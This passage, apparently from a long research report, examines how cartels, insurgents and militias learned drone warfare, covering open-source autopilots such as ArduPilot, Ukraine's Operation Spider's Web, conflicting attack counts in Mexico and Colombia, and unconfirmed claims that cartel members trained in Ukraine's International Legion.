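Integrating drones and payloads takes a lot of work, even for professionals. In July 2026, engineers from 14 companies spent two days making their drones and payloads work with a new military version of Dronecode's messaging protocol, and got seven combinations working. Dronecode's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) quotes one participant, Olaf Hichwa of the drone maker Neros, as saying that each new payload currently takes weeks of custom engineering for every type of drone. Hichwa has a reason to stress the problem, because he is promoting his own standard to remove this work. Still, competing companies probably would not have sent engineers if the problem were small. If MAVLink-Military succeeds, integration will take less work for the companies that adopt it, and perhaps eventually for others who can read the public standard.

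Resistance to jamming is probably the hardest capability to copy. The Swedish article reports that the vast majority of drones on both sides in Ukraine rely on open-source software. One Russian group that had started by collecting donations for soldiers began developing its own version in 2024 and issued new releases every month or even every two weeks. The developers seem to have received constant reports from the front, because they knew which release still worked best in which area. The article counts at least 25 Russian versions, only about four of which were updated regularly during 2025, and says Telegram likely still carries this group's software to Russian drone units.

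This is very close to the route that worries governments, in which hobbyists write code, soldiers improve it in a war, and people share it through a messaging app. But an armed group that obtained a copy would have software adapted to Ukrainian jammers as they were on one date, without the pilots' reports that kept it useful. An old copy might still work well against a police force with no jammers, but it would soon fall behind against an army that keeps changing its equipment.

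Myanmar's rebels face an army of that kind. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* reports that jamming has severely eroded their drone operations, and the analyst Su Mon Thant told DW that almost every major battalion now has jammers. Two years earlier, Talk With Rattan's *Drones Changed This Civil War, and Linked Rebels to the World* (2024), a repost of a New York Times report, described a rebel drone commander, known as 3D, who was looking for a solution from the Ukrainian front. In the meantime, the rebels' best chance to fly came when the army paused its jamming to launch its own drones. Free flight software was available throughout, but resistance to interference also depends on the components, according to a reply in *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, a thread on the project's forum.

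### From a hobby website to Russia's bomber bases

ArduPilot's history starts in May 2007, when Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of Wired magazine, set up a website called DIY Drones while building a drone from a Lego robotics kit. A year later, Mellis (2008), in *ArduPilot and other Arduino-based DIY Drones projects*, described a $110 system for model planes, billed as "the world's cheapest autopilot", and noted that the group published its source code. In September 2008, Jordi Muñoz, whom Anderson had met through the site, won a competition with a model helicopter that could fly itself. Anderson and Muñoz founded a company, 3D Robotics, in 2009, and the following winter Jason Short rewrote the software from scratch. Anderson later wrote on a page hosted by Dronecode about bringing advanced drone technology to "regular people".

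The achievements in the project's history are civilian. They include three wins for a Canberra team in an Australian drone contest, a delivery drone that entered the Smithsonian's collection, and the first report of a successful search and rescue, in 2014, when an ArduPilot plane helped to find a missing light aircraft in Florida. In March 2016 3D Robotics cut jobs and stopped funding the project, and its developers formed a non-profit. Later that year the Dronecode foundation expelled ArduPilot in a dispute over money and licences rather than weapons. ArduPilot's licence requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share the changed code, and Dronecode's top tier of members outvoted the rest to remove projects with that licence.

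In their code of conduct, ArduPilot's developers say their aim is autonomous vehicles "for the peaceful benefit of all" and promise not to knowingly support the weaponisation of systems that use the software (ArduPilot, 2018).

In Operation Spider's Web on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service (SBU) launched 117 FPV drones from lorries parked near four Russian air bases and hit long-range bombers on the ground. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones used ArduPilot, and CEPA's *Ukraine Attack* says images released the same day confirm this.

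CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that ArduPilot kept each drone stable and on its heading while it waited for the next command. The pilots were outside Russia and flew over a connection with a considerable delay, which would normally make an FPV drone almost impossible to control. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) adds that the drones could continue along their paths by themselves. Hobbyists had been using this kind of stabilisation and route following for more than a decade, and neither needs AI.

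It is less clear whether AI helped steer the drones into the aircraft. Chatham House and the Council on Foreign Relations both mention reports that Ukraine had trained recognition software on old Soviet aircraft in its museums. CSIS thinks AI-assisted targeting is likely but says nobody has confirmed it publicly, though it treats such targeting as established in one of the lessons it draws. CEPA found no direct evidence. If the reports are true, they show how much good data matters, since Ukraine happened to own retired examples of the aircraft it wanted to hit.

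ArduPilot's creators were astonished. Anderson wrote on LinkedIn, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." Short wrote on X that drones running the software had just taken out half of Russia's strategic bombers, and added, "I just wanted to make flying robots." His figure was almost certainly too high. Ukraine claimed to have hit about a third of the aircraft that carry Russia's cruise missiles, and more than 40 aircraft in all. CEPA cites open-source estimates of at least 22 destroyed or damaged. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) gives an American estimate of about 20 hit, 10 of them destroyed.

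### What the operation needed besides software

Anyone could download ArduPilot in 2010, so access to the software cannot explain why the attack happened in 2025 or why it was Ukraine that carried it out.

According to CSIS, planning began more than 18 months before the attack. Ukrainian operatives smuggled around 150 drones into Russia and hid them in what looked like ordinary cargo. They reportedly hired Russian lorry drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, and told them where and when to park. The operatives left Russia before the launch. CEPA infers that the planners combined satellite images, intercepted communications and local informants. At CSIS's estimate of $600–1,000 each, the drones cost at most $150,000 in total, which must have been a small part of the operation's cost.

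Analysts who differ on the role of AI agree that the attack succeeded because of how it was planned and organised. CSIS credits organisation, reconnaissance and logistics, and CEPA credits planning, creativity and deception rather than advanced hardware. CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* compares the attack to a classic special-forces raid. On that reading, if ArduPilot had not existed, the SBU could probably have found another autopilot, though perhaps a more expensive or less flexible one, but it would still have had to build the smuggling network itself.

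Most armed groups could not carry out a similar attack, even with the same code, but this is less true of smaller attacks. The cartel that sent drones to the prosecutor's office in Tijuana did not need to cross Siberia or know where bombers would be parked. When a target is close and poorly defended, controlling the drone is a larger part of the job, so software that helps with control matters more.

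### Who is responsible for what the code does?

Open-source licences allow people to use software for any purpose. Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology, defended this to Hamill shortly after the attack. Brock said that Russia could equally well use ArduPilot, that the open-source community makes no judgement about who uses its work, and that lawmakers should decide what to forbid. Brock compared restricting open-source software because of a drone attack to banning knives after a stabbing.

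A licence with a clause against weapons would do little to stop a cartel, which already ignores laws that carry prison sentences. Such a clause might deter arms companies, since they have lawyers and can be sued. The comparison with knives is weaker, because a shop can refuse to sell a knife to a particular customer, while people who publish free code never meet most of their users and so can't turn them away. Some drone manufacturers do refuse customers. Holybro, which makes drone hardware, rules out sales for use in weapons and sales to countries including Russia, Iran and Syria in its *Code of Conduct*.

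ArduPilot's code of conduct tries to deal with this by barring developers from altering the software to support weapons, and from designing, testing or using weapons that run it. The project can ban developers who break these rules or reject their contributions. Its guidelines for AI-assisted contributions apply the same restrictions to code from chatbots and other AI tools. The rules don't bind someone who downloads the software and never contacts the project. In a forum thread called *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member of the development team acknowledged that people use ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The developer wrote that the team regretted this but could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses.

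Refusing support may do more good than the developer thought, because the people who wrote the software are the best placed to teach a beginner. When someone on the forum asked how ArduPilot coped with jamming in Ukraine, the project replied that it would not discuss military matters, though another member had already given a general answer about components. Losing the project's help would matter little to an army with its own engineers, but it might matter to an armed group with one self-taught technician. However, the technician could get around the refusal by asking the same question and saying the drone is for mapping.

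Dronecode, by contrast, started a working group in May 2026 on the military protocol that the 14 companies later tested. *Kicking Off the New MAVLink Military Working Group in Washington, D.C* lists targeting and engagement among the first subjects the group would cover and calls the work "dual-use by design". Supporters argue that armies need equipment from different manufacturers to work together, and that one neutral standard is better than several competing ones. The protocol standardizes how machines communicate, so it is of little use to a group without compatible payloads. But it is meant to remove some of the integration work that still makes these systems difficult to assemble. ArduPilot's developers presumably could not contribute to it under their own rules.

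Openness has benefits that would be hard to replace. The aircraft found in Florida is one example, and Brock mentions drones that carry blood between London hospitals. Farmers can survey their crops with a cheap drone instead of hiring a plane. Universities can study a working autopilot, change it and publish what they find. Security researchers can look for its flaws, as *Reverse Engineering* does. Closing the projects now would take these benefits away without taking the software from anyone who already has it. Other developers were maintaining their own version of ArduPilot's code as early as December 2010, so even its creators could not withdraw it. Whether new and more dangerous additions should be public is still an open question, and a better one than whether ArduPilot should have been.

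Some of the blame also belongs elsewhere. Myanmar's rebels turned crop-spraying drones into weapons, and those were ordinary commercial products from China.

### Do armed groups use open-source flight software?

Many armed groups probably use open-source flight software, but documented cases are hard to find. An article for GNET lists the software among the things that became cheap and widely available as IS changed how it taught its supporters, but does not connect the software to a particular drone. Gamba's statement that armed groups could modify open-source control systems is an inference about what is possible. The ArduPilot developer who spoke of numerous conflicts was in a good position to know, but named no groups and gave no evidence.

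Armed groups wanted autopilots before free ones existed. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage recount in *On the Horizon* that a network in Virginia tried in the 2000s to obtain autopilot modules for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. The best evidence from a later programme is a set of 21 IS documents from a former IS facility in Mosul, all apparently from around 2015. A researcher embedded with an Iraqi military unit obtained them, and Combating Terrorism Center (2017) considers them genuine. They include a standard form on which drone operators had to enter their route coordinates, tick off equipment checks, and record whether the flight had succeeded. The coordinates suggest that IS used mission-planning software, but the published analysis does not identify it, and it could just as well have been commercial. The form also shows that IS had its own system for recording what went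 wrong, which it could not have obtained from a software repository.

Open-source software may also have been used in a January 2018 attack in Syria. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018) describes Russian reports that 13 homemade drones attacked the Khmeimim air base and the naval facility at Tartus. A Russian general, quoted in the trade digest Battle Updates, said that the drones needed special software and that the attackers could not have found the necessary target information on the internet. Russia took this as a sign that a state had helped. The investigative group Bellingcat, in a report quoted by VOA, called that claim dubious and found that the builders could have got everything fairly locally. The analyst Samuel Bendett, quoted in The National Interest's *Russia Came Under Attack by a 'Swarm' In Syria, Says Report*, said that fitting the navigation equipment took some expertise but that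 the equipment was on the open market. None of these sources says which software flew the drones. A free autopilot would fit their descriptions, but that is a guess.

The reporting from Myanmar comes closest to showing armed groups using what they download. Pilots there said they got designs for 3D-printed aircraft from groups on Discord and Telegram, along with advice on stopping commercial drones from revealing their location. The reporter watched one pilot practise on a Ukrainian drone simulator and crash repeatedly. This is good evidence that rebels use software and files from the internet, and that pilots still need a lot of practice. The reporting does not identify the flight-control software on their aircraft.

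Better evidence may already exist in the groups' videos. Bellingcat's *Identifying Small Drones from Screenshots and Displays* (2024) shows how researchers can identify a small drone from what appears on its pilot's screen, and released imagery confirmed ArduPilot's role in Spider's Web. The Centre for Information Resilience, a non-profit, had verified 1,400 videos of drone flights by Myanmar's resistance groups by June 2023. Checking such footage for signs of particular flight software would be tedious, but it could replace a good deal of speculation.

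For now the strongest case is indirect. If an overwhelming majority of the drones in Ukraine depend on open-source software, then groups elsewhere that fly similar FPV drones very likely depend on it too. They don't have to download it themselves, because manufacturers commonly install it on FPV flight controllers before selling them. Camera drones from companies like DJI come with the manufacturer's own software. Buyers of either kind of drone can therefore get flight software without needing the skill to write it.

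## How did criminal groups in Latin America learn drone warfare?

Mexican cartels were dropping explosives from drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they cannot have learned to do it from that war. In 2025 they began flying first-person-view (FPV) drones into targets, which takes far more skill than dropping explosives. News outlets in several countries have reported that cartel members joined Ukraine's forces to learn how, but nobody had publicly confirmed this by late 2026. There is better evidence for more ordinary explanations, such as hiring former soldiers, setting up workshops and practicing extensively.

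### From smuggling to FPV attacks

Cartels first used drones for smuggling and reconnaissance. Ginn and Goodwin date the first smuggling flights to 2010, though according to Brookings, reconnaissance came first. In 2015 a drone carried 13 kilograms of heroin across the US-Mexico border, and in 2019 a US border agent in El Paso saw one being used to monitor an illegal crossing. Both uses required little more than a shop-bought drone and someone who could fly it.

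In October 2017, Mexican police seized a quadcopter carrying an improvised explosive during a traffic stop, one of the first armed drones on record. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*, which describes the seizure, dates the Jalisco cartel's use of armed drones against rivals to 2020 at the latest. *Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems by FTO-Designated Mexico-Based Cartels* (2025), an assessment by the US National Counterterrorism Center and two other American agencies, says the cartel probably began in about 2021. The start dates of 2017 and 2020 conflict partly because the first is based on a seizure and the second on regular use. Mexico's defence ministry counted five drone attacks in 2020 and 107 in 2021, so more than a hundred took place before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

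The attacks became larger over the next two years. In March 2024 another cartel, La Nueva Familia Michoacana, bombed several communities over 72 hours, apparently to frighten people into leaving. Small Wars Journal's *Importing Warfare* (2026) reports that Mexico's defence secretary confirmed that year that bomb-dropping drones had killed or wounded soldiers.

The first cartel FPV drone that outside analysts know of was found, fairly intact, near the town of Ixtlán del Río in western Mexico around March 2025, and a video of it came out on 22 April. In Altman's *Cartel Members Fought In Ukraine To Learn FPV Drone Skills* (2025), Stefano Ritondale of the intelligence company Artorias says that sources in the cartels mostly agreed that the Jalisco cartel had tried and failed to hit a faction of the Sinaloa Cartel. This account of who flew the drone rests on the word of unnamed criminals. *The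 Future of Criminal Drone Use in Latin America* (Ziemer, 2025) describes several more cases over the following months, some identified from equipment that Mexican forces had seized.

Amaya writes in *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*, a CNN report with data up to August 2026, that the experts CNN consulted knew of no "kamikaze" drones in the hands of the region's criminals. The experts may have meant purpose-built military weapons. If they meant any drone that a pilot flies into a target, the recovered and seized drones are good evidence that they were wrong.

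Accounts of the October 2025 attack in Tijuana differ. Bensman (2026), in *How the Drug Lords Learned Drone War in Ukraine*, calls it a coordinated attack by three FPV drones. Brookings describes a single off-the-shelf drone with a primitive explosive. If Brookings is right about the type of drone, the attack needed none of the special skills pilots learn in Ukraine.

The cartels' own experience and equipment from ordinary shops are probably enough to explain how they came to drop explosives from drones. But years of dropping grenades from a hovering camera drone would have taught their pilots only part of what they needed to fly FPV drones, so someone else may have taught them the rest.

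### Why the counts differ so much

In *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025*, Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues (2026) counted 221 attacks in Mexico from 2021 to 2025, of which 27 killed a total of 77 people. The team works at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It used public information, including records from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit that monitors political violence. According to NCITE's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026), the Mexican attacks make up roughly 13 per cent of all drone attacks worldwide by organisations on the US list of terrorist groups.

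*Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of the study, attributes 42 of the 221 incidents, or about 19 per cent, to the Jalisco cartel and 12.6 per cent to La Nueva Familia Michoacana. The researchers could not tell which group was behind 136 incidents. Among the remaining 85, the Jalisco cartel's share is about half. Its true share could fall within a wide range, and it may be easier to identify than smaller groups because it shows off its drones on social media.

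Mexico's defence ministry reports far more attacks than NCITE does. Its figures, which CSIS reproduces, total 605 from 2020 to mid-2023, and its count for the first half of 2023 alone is higher than NCITE's for five years. Border Report, an American news outlet, gives much lower figures for Mexico and also credits them to CSIS. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives both official and ACLED figures for Colombia, and these also differ.

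| Who counted | Reported by | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico's defence ministry | CSIS | 5 | 107 | 233 | 260 (first half) | – | – |
| CSIS, for Mexico | Border Report | – | – | – | 35 | 77 | – |
| Colombia's defence ministry | The Guardian | – | – | – | 0 | 61 | 333 |
| ACLED, for Colombia | The Guardian | – | – | – | 1 | 38 | 149 |

*Importing Warfare* gives "over 260" incidents for 2023, as if for the whole year. This is almost certainly the ministry's figure for January to June, so the ministry's total for 2023 was presumably a good deal higher.

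The gap most likely exists because armies and researchers hear about different attacks. An army learns of attacks from its own patrols and garrisons. Researchers who work from public information can count only the attacks that someone has publicly reported, and much of the fighting takes place in rural parts of Michoacán and Guerrero, where few reporters go. Colombian figures support this explanation. The ministry's figure for 2025 is more than twice ACLED's, even though it covers only attacks on the security forces, while ACLED also includes attacks on civilians and rival groups.

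Totals also depend on what is counted and how it is defined. NCITE recorded the 72-hour campaign of March 2024 as 15 incidents. Counting explosives would give a higher total, since the cartel dropped more than 20 according to the summary of NCITE's study and more than 40 according to NCITE's webinar notes. *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), lists 119 officially reported incidents in Colombia in 2024 but only 61 "effective" attacks. Mexico's ministry may be using a broad definition, but CSIS does not provide it.

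These totals can be used to compare countries only if the same organisation counted both. They are more useful for trends. Both Colombian series rise steeply, as do ACLED's regional figures. Amaya reports that ACLED has recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America since 2018, more than 72 per cent of them after the start of 2025.

### Did cartel members train in Ukraine?

The story that cartel members joined Ukraine's International Legion goes back to a single article, which the French outlet Intelligence Online published on 29 July 2025 and attributed to intelligence sources. The Insider's *Ukraine to probe suspected infiltration of its military by Latin American cartel* summarises it. In June, Mexico's intelligence agency sent a confidential memo to the SBU, Ukraine's security service, warning that Mexican volunteers had joined the Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. The SBU and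 Ukrainian military intelligence then began jointly investigating several Spanish-speaking units. They suspected that some Mexicans and Colombians had asked to join drone units so that they could later use the training for criminal organisations, and that private security firms in both countries had helped move people into Ukraine.

The most detailed case is a Mexican with the alias "Águila-7", who registered in March 2024 under a false Salvadoran identity. Defense News adds that he took drone training in Lviv, where his instructors became suspicious because he already knew so much. Background checks reportedly found "probable connections" to a Mexican special forces unit. If this is accurate, he already had relevant skills before he trained in Ukraine. Defense News also reports that at least three former fighters of the FARC, the Colombian guerrilla army that signed a peace deal in 2016,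 had passed through the Legion on forged papers.

Very little of this is confirmed beyond the fact that many Latin Americans have fought for Ukraine. The Mexican memo and the Ukrainian investigation are known only from Intelligence Online's unnamed sources, and neither government has published the memo or any findings. Altman asked all three agencies for comment and could not independently verify the claims. None of the accounts identifies anyone who trained in the Legion and then flew a drone for a cartel.

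Others repeated the claim with more certainty. The Insider wrote that investigators "suspect" the volunteers, but bne IntelliNews' *Mexican cartels exploit Ukraine war to acquire military drone technology* (2025) wrote that Ukrainian counterintelligence "has discovered" the scheme. A year later, *Importing Warfare* stated as fact that cartels had sent members to Ukraine, and said that Águila-7 was suspected of ties to the Zetas cartel. Defense News had said of the Zetas only that some former special forces soldiers joined them in the past. Ginn and Goodwin write that the risk "has already become reality", but their source for the cartel member in the Legion is an October 2025 article in The Telegraph.

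Sources also disagree about the date of the Mexican warning. dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site, puts it in early summer 2025, but *Importing Warfare* says that reports of cartel members training with the Legion had emerged by 2024. The later date is much more likely. Altman, writing in July 2025, called the memo recent, and the earlier date may come from a confusion with the month when Águila-7 registered. A warning in June 2025 would have come after the first cartel FPV drone turned up in Mexico. That discovery may have prompted Mexican intelligence to look for people who could have learned in Ukraine, though this is a guess.

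Later reporting has made the allegation more plausible without confirming it. According to Statement's *Latin American volunteers*, several members of the Legion told The Telegraph that background checks were rare. This suggests that a cartel member could have joined, but not that one did. Forces News' *Foreign volunteers who fought for Ukraine being courted by Latin American drug* describes one man as a member of the Brazilian gang Red Command who passed Ukrainian screening, but does not say that he learned to fly drones or took any skill home.

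The best new evidence comes from a Colombian aid worker in Ukraine, quoted by the Financial Times in August 2026, who said that former Colombian paramilitaries, guerrillas and soldiers were learning together to operate drones. This is first-hand testimony that the training takes place, but it does not show what the trainees do afterwards. Most of them presumably enlisted for the pay or because they support Ukraine.

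Bensman cites that article in a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, and wants Washington to withhold aid until Ukraine expels cartel members. Bensman acknowledged in September 2026 that neither American intelligence nor the media had publicly verified that the problem was continuing. Bensman also says the claims "remain undisputed", but that is weak evidence because the agencies involved have said almost nothing in public.

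The origin of such stories also calls for caution. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, describes Russian campaigns against foreign recruitment for Ukraine, including from Latin America, in *Mass deaths and organs of foreign soldiers ending up on the black market*. A story about criminals in the Legion would suit those campaigns. But Intelligence Online quoted an unnamed SBU official who said that "Ukraine has become a platform for the global dissemination of FPV tactics". If the quotation is genuine, at least one Ukrainian official took the problem seriously. The allegation is plausible, but after more than a year it still rests mainly on anonymous officials.

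### Veterans, workshops and practice

Cartels can get pilots with experience of Ukraine by hiring volunteers who come home from the war, without sending anyone there. Forces News says that cartels are "reportedly" recruiting these volunteers and want skilled drone pilots most. The recruits could have enlisted with genuine papers and no criminal past, so better screening in Ukraine would not stop them. This route seems more likely to be common than infiltration, although Forces News gives no example of a pilot who accepted an offer.

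Cartels have long hired soldiers. InSight Crime, an organisation that investigates organised crime, says that Mexican groups have sought out former Colombian military personnel to improve how they attach explosives to drones. Amaya quotes this without names or numbers, so it is an analyst's claim rather than a documented case. Still, it fits what Kenney found about bomb-makers, and Colombia has many veterans who worked with explosives.

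There is better evidence that the Jalisco cartel trains its own people. Mexican police raids have found workshops where its members modified drones, according to NCITE. CSIS describes a unit of "Drone Operators" with its own insignia, and NCTC says the cartel has a trained group of operators. A permanent unit gives beginners somewhere to practise and an experienced person to correct their mistakes. It also makes the cartel less dependent on outsiders, because one good instructor can train many pilots. Ziemer thinks drone expertise in Latin American groups is still limited to a fairly small share of their members.

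Cartels also get a lot of flying practice. NCTC says that by early 2025 several of them were making hundreds of drone flights a day, mostly to watch American border authorities. These flights must produce pilots who can judge distance, cope with wind and bring a drone back, though they don't teach anyone to drop a bomb or fly an FPV drone. A cartel can choose the best of these pilots for harder work.

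Criminal groups get their drones from shops. Austin Doctor, one of the NCITE researchers, says buyers face relatively fewer limits than with firearms and can get much of what they need through normal retail. Brookings mentions Amazon and Alibaba as sellers of cheap drones that can carry heavier loads. It is much less clear which sellers the cartels use, and CSIS says governments are only beginning to understand this. Money is not the main obstacle for the larger groups. CSIS describes a photograph of a Sinaloa Cartel member carrying a drone jammer that costs about $100,000. Retail supply explains how attacks became so numerous, but not how pilots learned to fly FPV drones.

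### Colombia's guerrillas and former guerrillas

Colombia now has more drone attacks than any other country in Latin America. The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026) reported in June, using ACLED's data, that Colombia had overtaken Mexico. Armed groups made 318 attacks in 2026 by 1 October, or about one every 20 hours, according to The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026). If this figure follows the defence ministry's method, the total for 2026 will be around 425 at this rate, compared with 333 in 2025.

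Many of the attackers are insurgents as well as criminals. They include the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla force, and factions of the FARC that rejected or abandoned the peace deal. UNMAS says they appear to be trying to control the routes and areas that drug trafficking and illegal mining depend on, rather than to defeat the army.

Colombian armed groups began much as the Mexican cartels did. In 2018, people in Tumaco, near the border with Ecuador, reported drones monitoring illegal coca crops. A year later, the armed forces stopped two drones carrying explosives in the same town, the first documented case in Colombia. Attacks increased sharply only in 2024. UNMAS links the increase to the suspension of a ceasefire that March, which suggests that groups may have attacked more because they were fighting more, not only because they had learned something new.

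UNMAS attributes much of the Colombian groups' ability with drones to experience from the civil war. After 2016, the dissident factions recruited former FARC explosives experts, who adapted their knowledge to drones. Because the groups were already strong in explosives, they mainly had to find pilots. They train new operators on basic, non-professional models and hire technicians who can modify the aircraft. If InSight Crime is right about the Colombian veterans, Mexican cartels already had pilots and went looking for people who knew explosives.

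Armed groups also found it easier to find experienced drone pilots to hire or pressure. The number of pilots registered with Colombia's aviation authority rose from 12 in 2023 to 4,497 in 2025. Much of this increase probably reflects people registering for the first time, since hobbyists had been flying for years, but armed groups still had far more pilots to choose from.

FPV attacks in Colombia began at about the same time as in Mexico. Ziemer dates one of the first to June 2025, and a month later a rebel group used a one-way drone against a navy patrol boat but did little damage. Colombian officials told the Financial Times in 2026 that such drones were widely used. However, a Colombian drone pilot in Ukraine told the newspaper that pilots had still not learned to reproduce some of the technology or set the explosive charges. Ziemer also mentions an allegation that Russia has trained Colombian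 armed groups, but gives no details.

Some of the most alarming claims about Colombia are poorly supported. Ginn and Goodwin state that criminals brought down a police helicopter with a drone in August 2025. UNMAS says the cause could have been a drone or mines at an improvised landing site, so the incident does not prove that the groups can shoot down aircraft. UNMAS appears to attribute 464 military casualties in 2023 and 938 in 2025 to drones. The 2023 figure cannot be right, because the defence ministry recorded no drone attacks that year. Both figures probably cover casualties from all kinds of attack.

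### Brazil's gangs

Brazilian gangs have had more time than most to get used to drones. Since at least 2014, they have used them instead of carrier pigeons to smuggle phones, drugs and other goods into prisons. Some gangs later began using drones to watch the police and drop explosives. In October 2025, when about 2,500 police and soldiers entered two groups of favelas in Rio de Janeiro to fight Red Command, footage showed a bomb being dropped on them from the air. The raid left dozens of people dead, though Amaya does not attribute any of the deaths to the bomb.

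*Organized Crime Adopts the Latest Technologies in the Drone-IED Arms Race* (McDermott and Bonello, 2026) lists gang warfare in Rio and the Jalisco cartel's drone unit as examples of the same trend. Brazil's case seems the simplest of the three. A gang that has spent years delivering parcels over prison walls by drone already has people who can fly a load to a chosen spot and release it. It would still need explosives, but it could think of dropping them without the example of a foreign war. The Red Command member in Ukraine is the only reported link between a Brazilian gang and training there.

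### What the groups learned online

There is no direct evidence that Brazilian gangs learned drone warfare through forums or messaging apps. InSight Crime says that Russian and Ukrainian drones set a precedent for criminal innovation in the region, but this judgement about influence does not describe how anyone learned drone warfare.

The evidence from Colombia is similar. UNMAS reviewed documents and interviewed people who deal with the problem. It identified former combatants, hired technicians and commercial suppliers as sources of drone expertise, and cited reports of volunteers in Ukraine. It did not describe an online forum or messaging channel, but this is weak evidence that online learning played a small part, because the interviewees would have had little chance to see it.

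There are more claims about Mexico but hardly more evidence. GNET says that cartel members adapt Ukrainian tactics "through online learning environments", but it cites the same Small Wars Journal summary that it uses for the Legion story. *Importing Warfare* mentions digital repositories and AI but gives no case of a cartel learning from them. Brookings writes that cartels learn by watching the war in Ukraine, and Paddy Ginn told CNN that criminal groups are paying attention to the tactics used there. Both are experienced observers, but these are inferences. None of these sources cites a recovered chat, a seized phone or a cartel member who describes learning from a channel.

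The closest thing to direct evidence is a video Ziemer mentions, in which alleged Jalisco cartel members discuss how to set up drones for one-way attacks. It shows that members share this knowledge and that some of it ends up online, where other groups could find it, but it does not show where the people in the video learned it.

Cartel vehicles are better evidence that cartels watch the war in Ukraine. By 2023, at least one homemade armoured truck had a metal cage on top to protect it from drones, much like those on Russian and Ukrainian tanks. Nobody has shown that the builders copied it from footage, but they could easily have done so, because a photograph shows most of what a welder needs to know. The first known cartel FPV drone appeared about two years later, although footage of FPV attacks had been just as easy to find. Cartels may not have needed FPV drones sooner, but the delay is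 also consistent with FPV attacks being harder to copy from footage, because pilots have to practise flying.

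## How did insurgents and militias learn drone warfare?

Insurgents armed drones before the cartels did, and outsiders know more about how some insurgent groups learned to do it. A researcher brought IS paperwork out of Mosul, journalists have visited rebel workshops in Myanmar, and UN monitors regularly publish what governments tell them about jihadist groups.

### The Islamic State's programme

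IS began buying drones in 2014, at first for reconnaissance and to film propaganda, and was using them in attacks by 2016. According to *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026), a unit called the Unmanned Aircraft of the Mujahideen came under the group's committee for military manufacturing, and IS recruited people with backgrounds in science and engineering to develop its weapons. Its front companies and ordinary suppliers were spread across Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

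Some IS pilots could therefore have been flying for two years before the group armed its drones. In October 2016 an explosive hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the aircraft, the first time IS had killed with a drone, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. Three months later the group released a video with nearly a dozen examples of drones dropping munitions fairly accurately. Because IS could leave out its misses, the video shows that the method sometimes worked but not how often.

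Dass, citing Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), says IS's main innovation was to combine sophisticated commercial drones with crude parts of its own. Manufacturers had already solved the hard problem of keeping drones steady. Dass found it unclear whether IS was imitating another group. It is also unclear how much IS's engineers learned from hobbyists.

IS's drone programme was large for its time. An article for the Combating Terrorism Center quotes the American general Raymond Thomas, who recalled a day in early 2017 when 70 drones flew and nearly stopped the Iraqi advance on Mosul. It also cites the researcher Håvard Haugstvedt, who used public sources to count 252 drone attacks by non-state groups in 2017, mostly from IS's defence of Mosul and Raqqa, and 35 in 2018, after IS had lost both cities. Less fighting would have reduced the number anyway, but IS presumably still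 had some of its specialists and designs in 2018, and they were of little use without workshops, supply routes and a front line.

### Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and the reported Ukrainian help

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, had a similar programme. Dass says that its drone unit, the Al-Shaheen brigade, spent more than ten years on research, development and training. That figure must include work by earlier groups, because HTS took its name only in 2017. According to GNET (2024), HTS trained its drone units on flight simulators in a classroom and then in the field before giving them weapons. Dass thinks that HTS largely copied IS, and that IS also influenced the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a Kurdish group that fought IS. Both claims are inferences, though enemies on the same battlefield do see each other's methods.

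Shortly after Assad fell, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that HTS had also received help from Ukraine. His column, *Syrian rebels had help from Ukraine in humiliating Russia*, cites unnamed sources familiar with Ukraine's military activities abroad, who say that its intelligence service sent about 20 experienced drone operators and about 150 FPV drones to the rebels' headquarters in Idlib. Russia had already accused Ukraine of supplying drones and training rebels, but according to DroneXL's *Ukraine Allegedly Supplied Drones to Syrian Rebels* (2024), Moscow offered no corroboration and Ukraine denied it. Ignatius's sources make the story more credible, but no official has confirmed it on the record.

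The dates limit how much the Ukrainians could have taught. If the column is right, they arrived in early November, two or three weeks before the rebel offensive began on 27 November. That was enough time to show trained pilots some FPV techniques, or to fly missions for them, but far too little to create a drone force. GNET thinks the help probably advanced HTS's capabilities. Western intelligence sources thought it played only a modest role in Assad's fall, according to Russia Matters' *Ukraine Helped Syrian Rebels Deliver Blow to Russia* (2024). The two assessments are compatible, since 20 good instructors are more useful to a group that already has pilots than to one that has none.

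### Hezbollah, the Houthis and Iran

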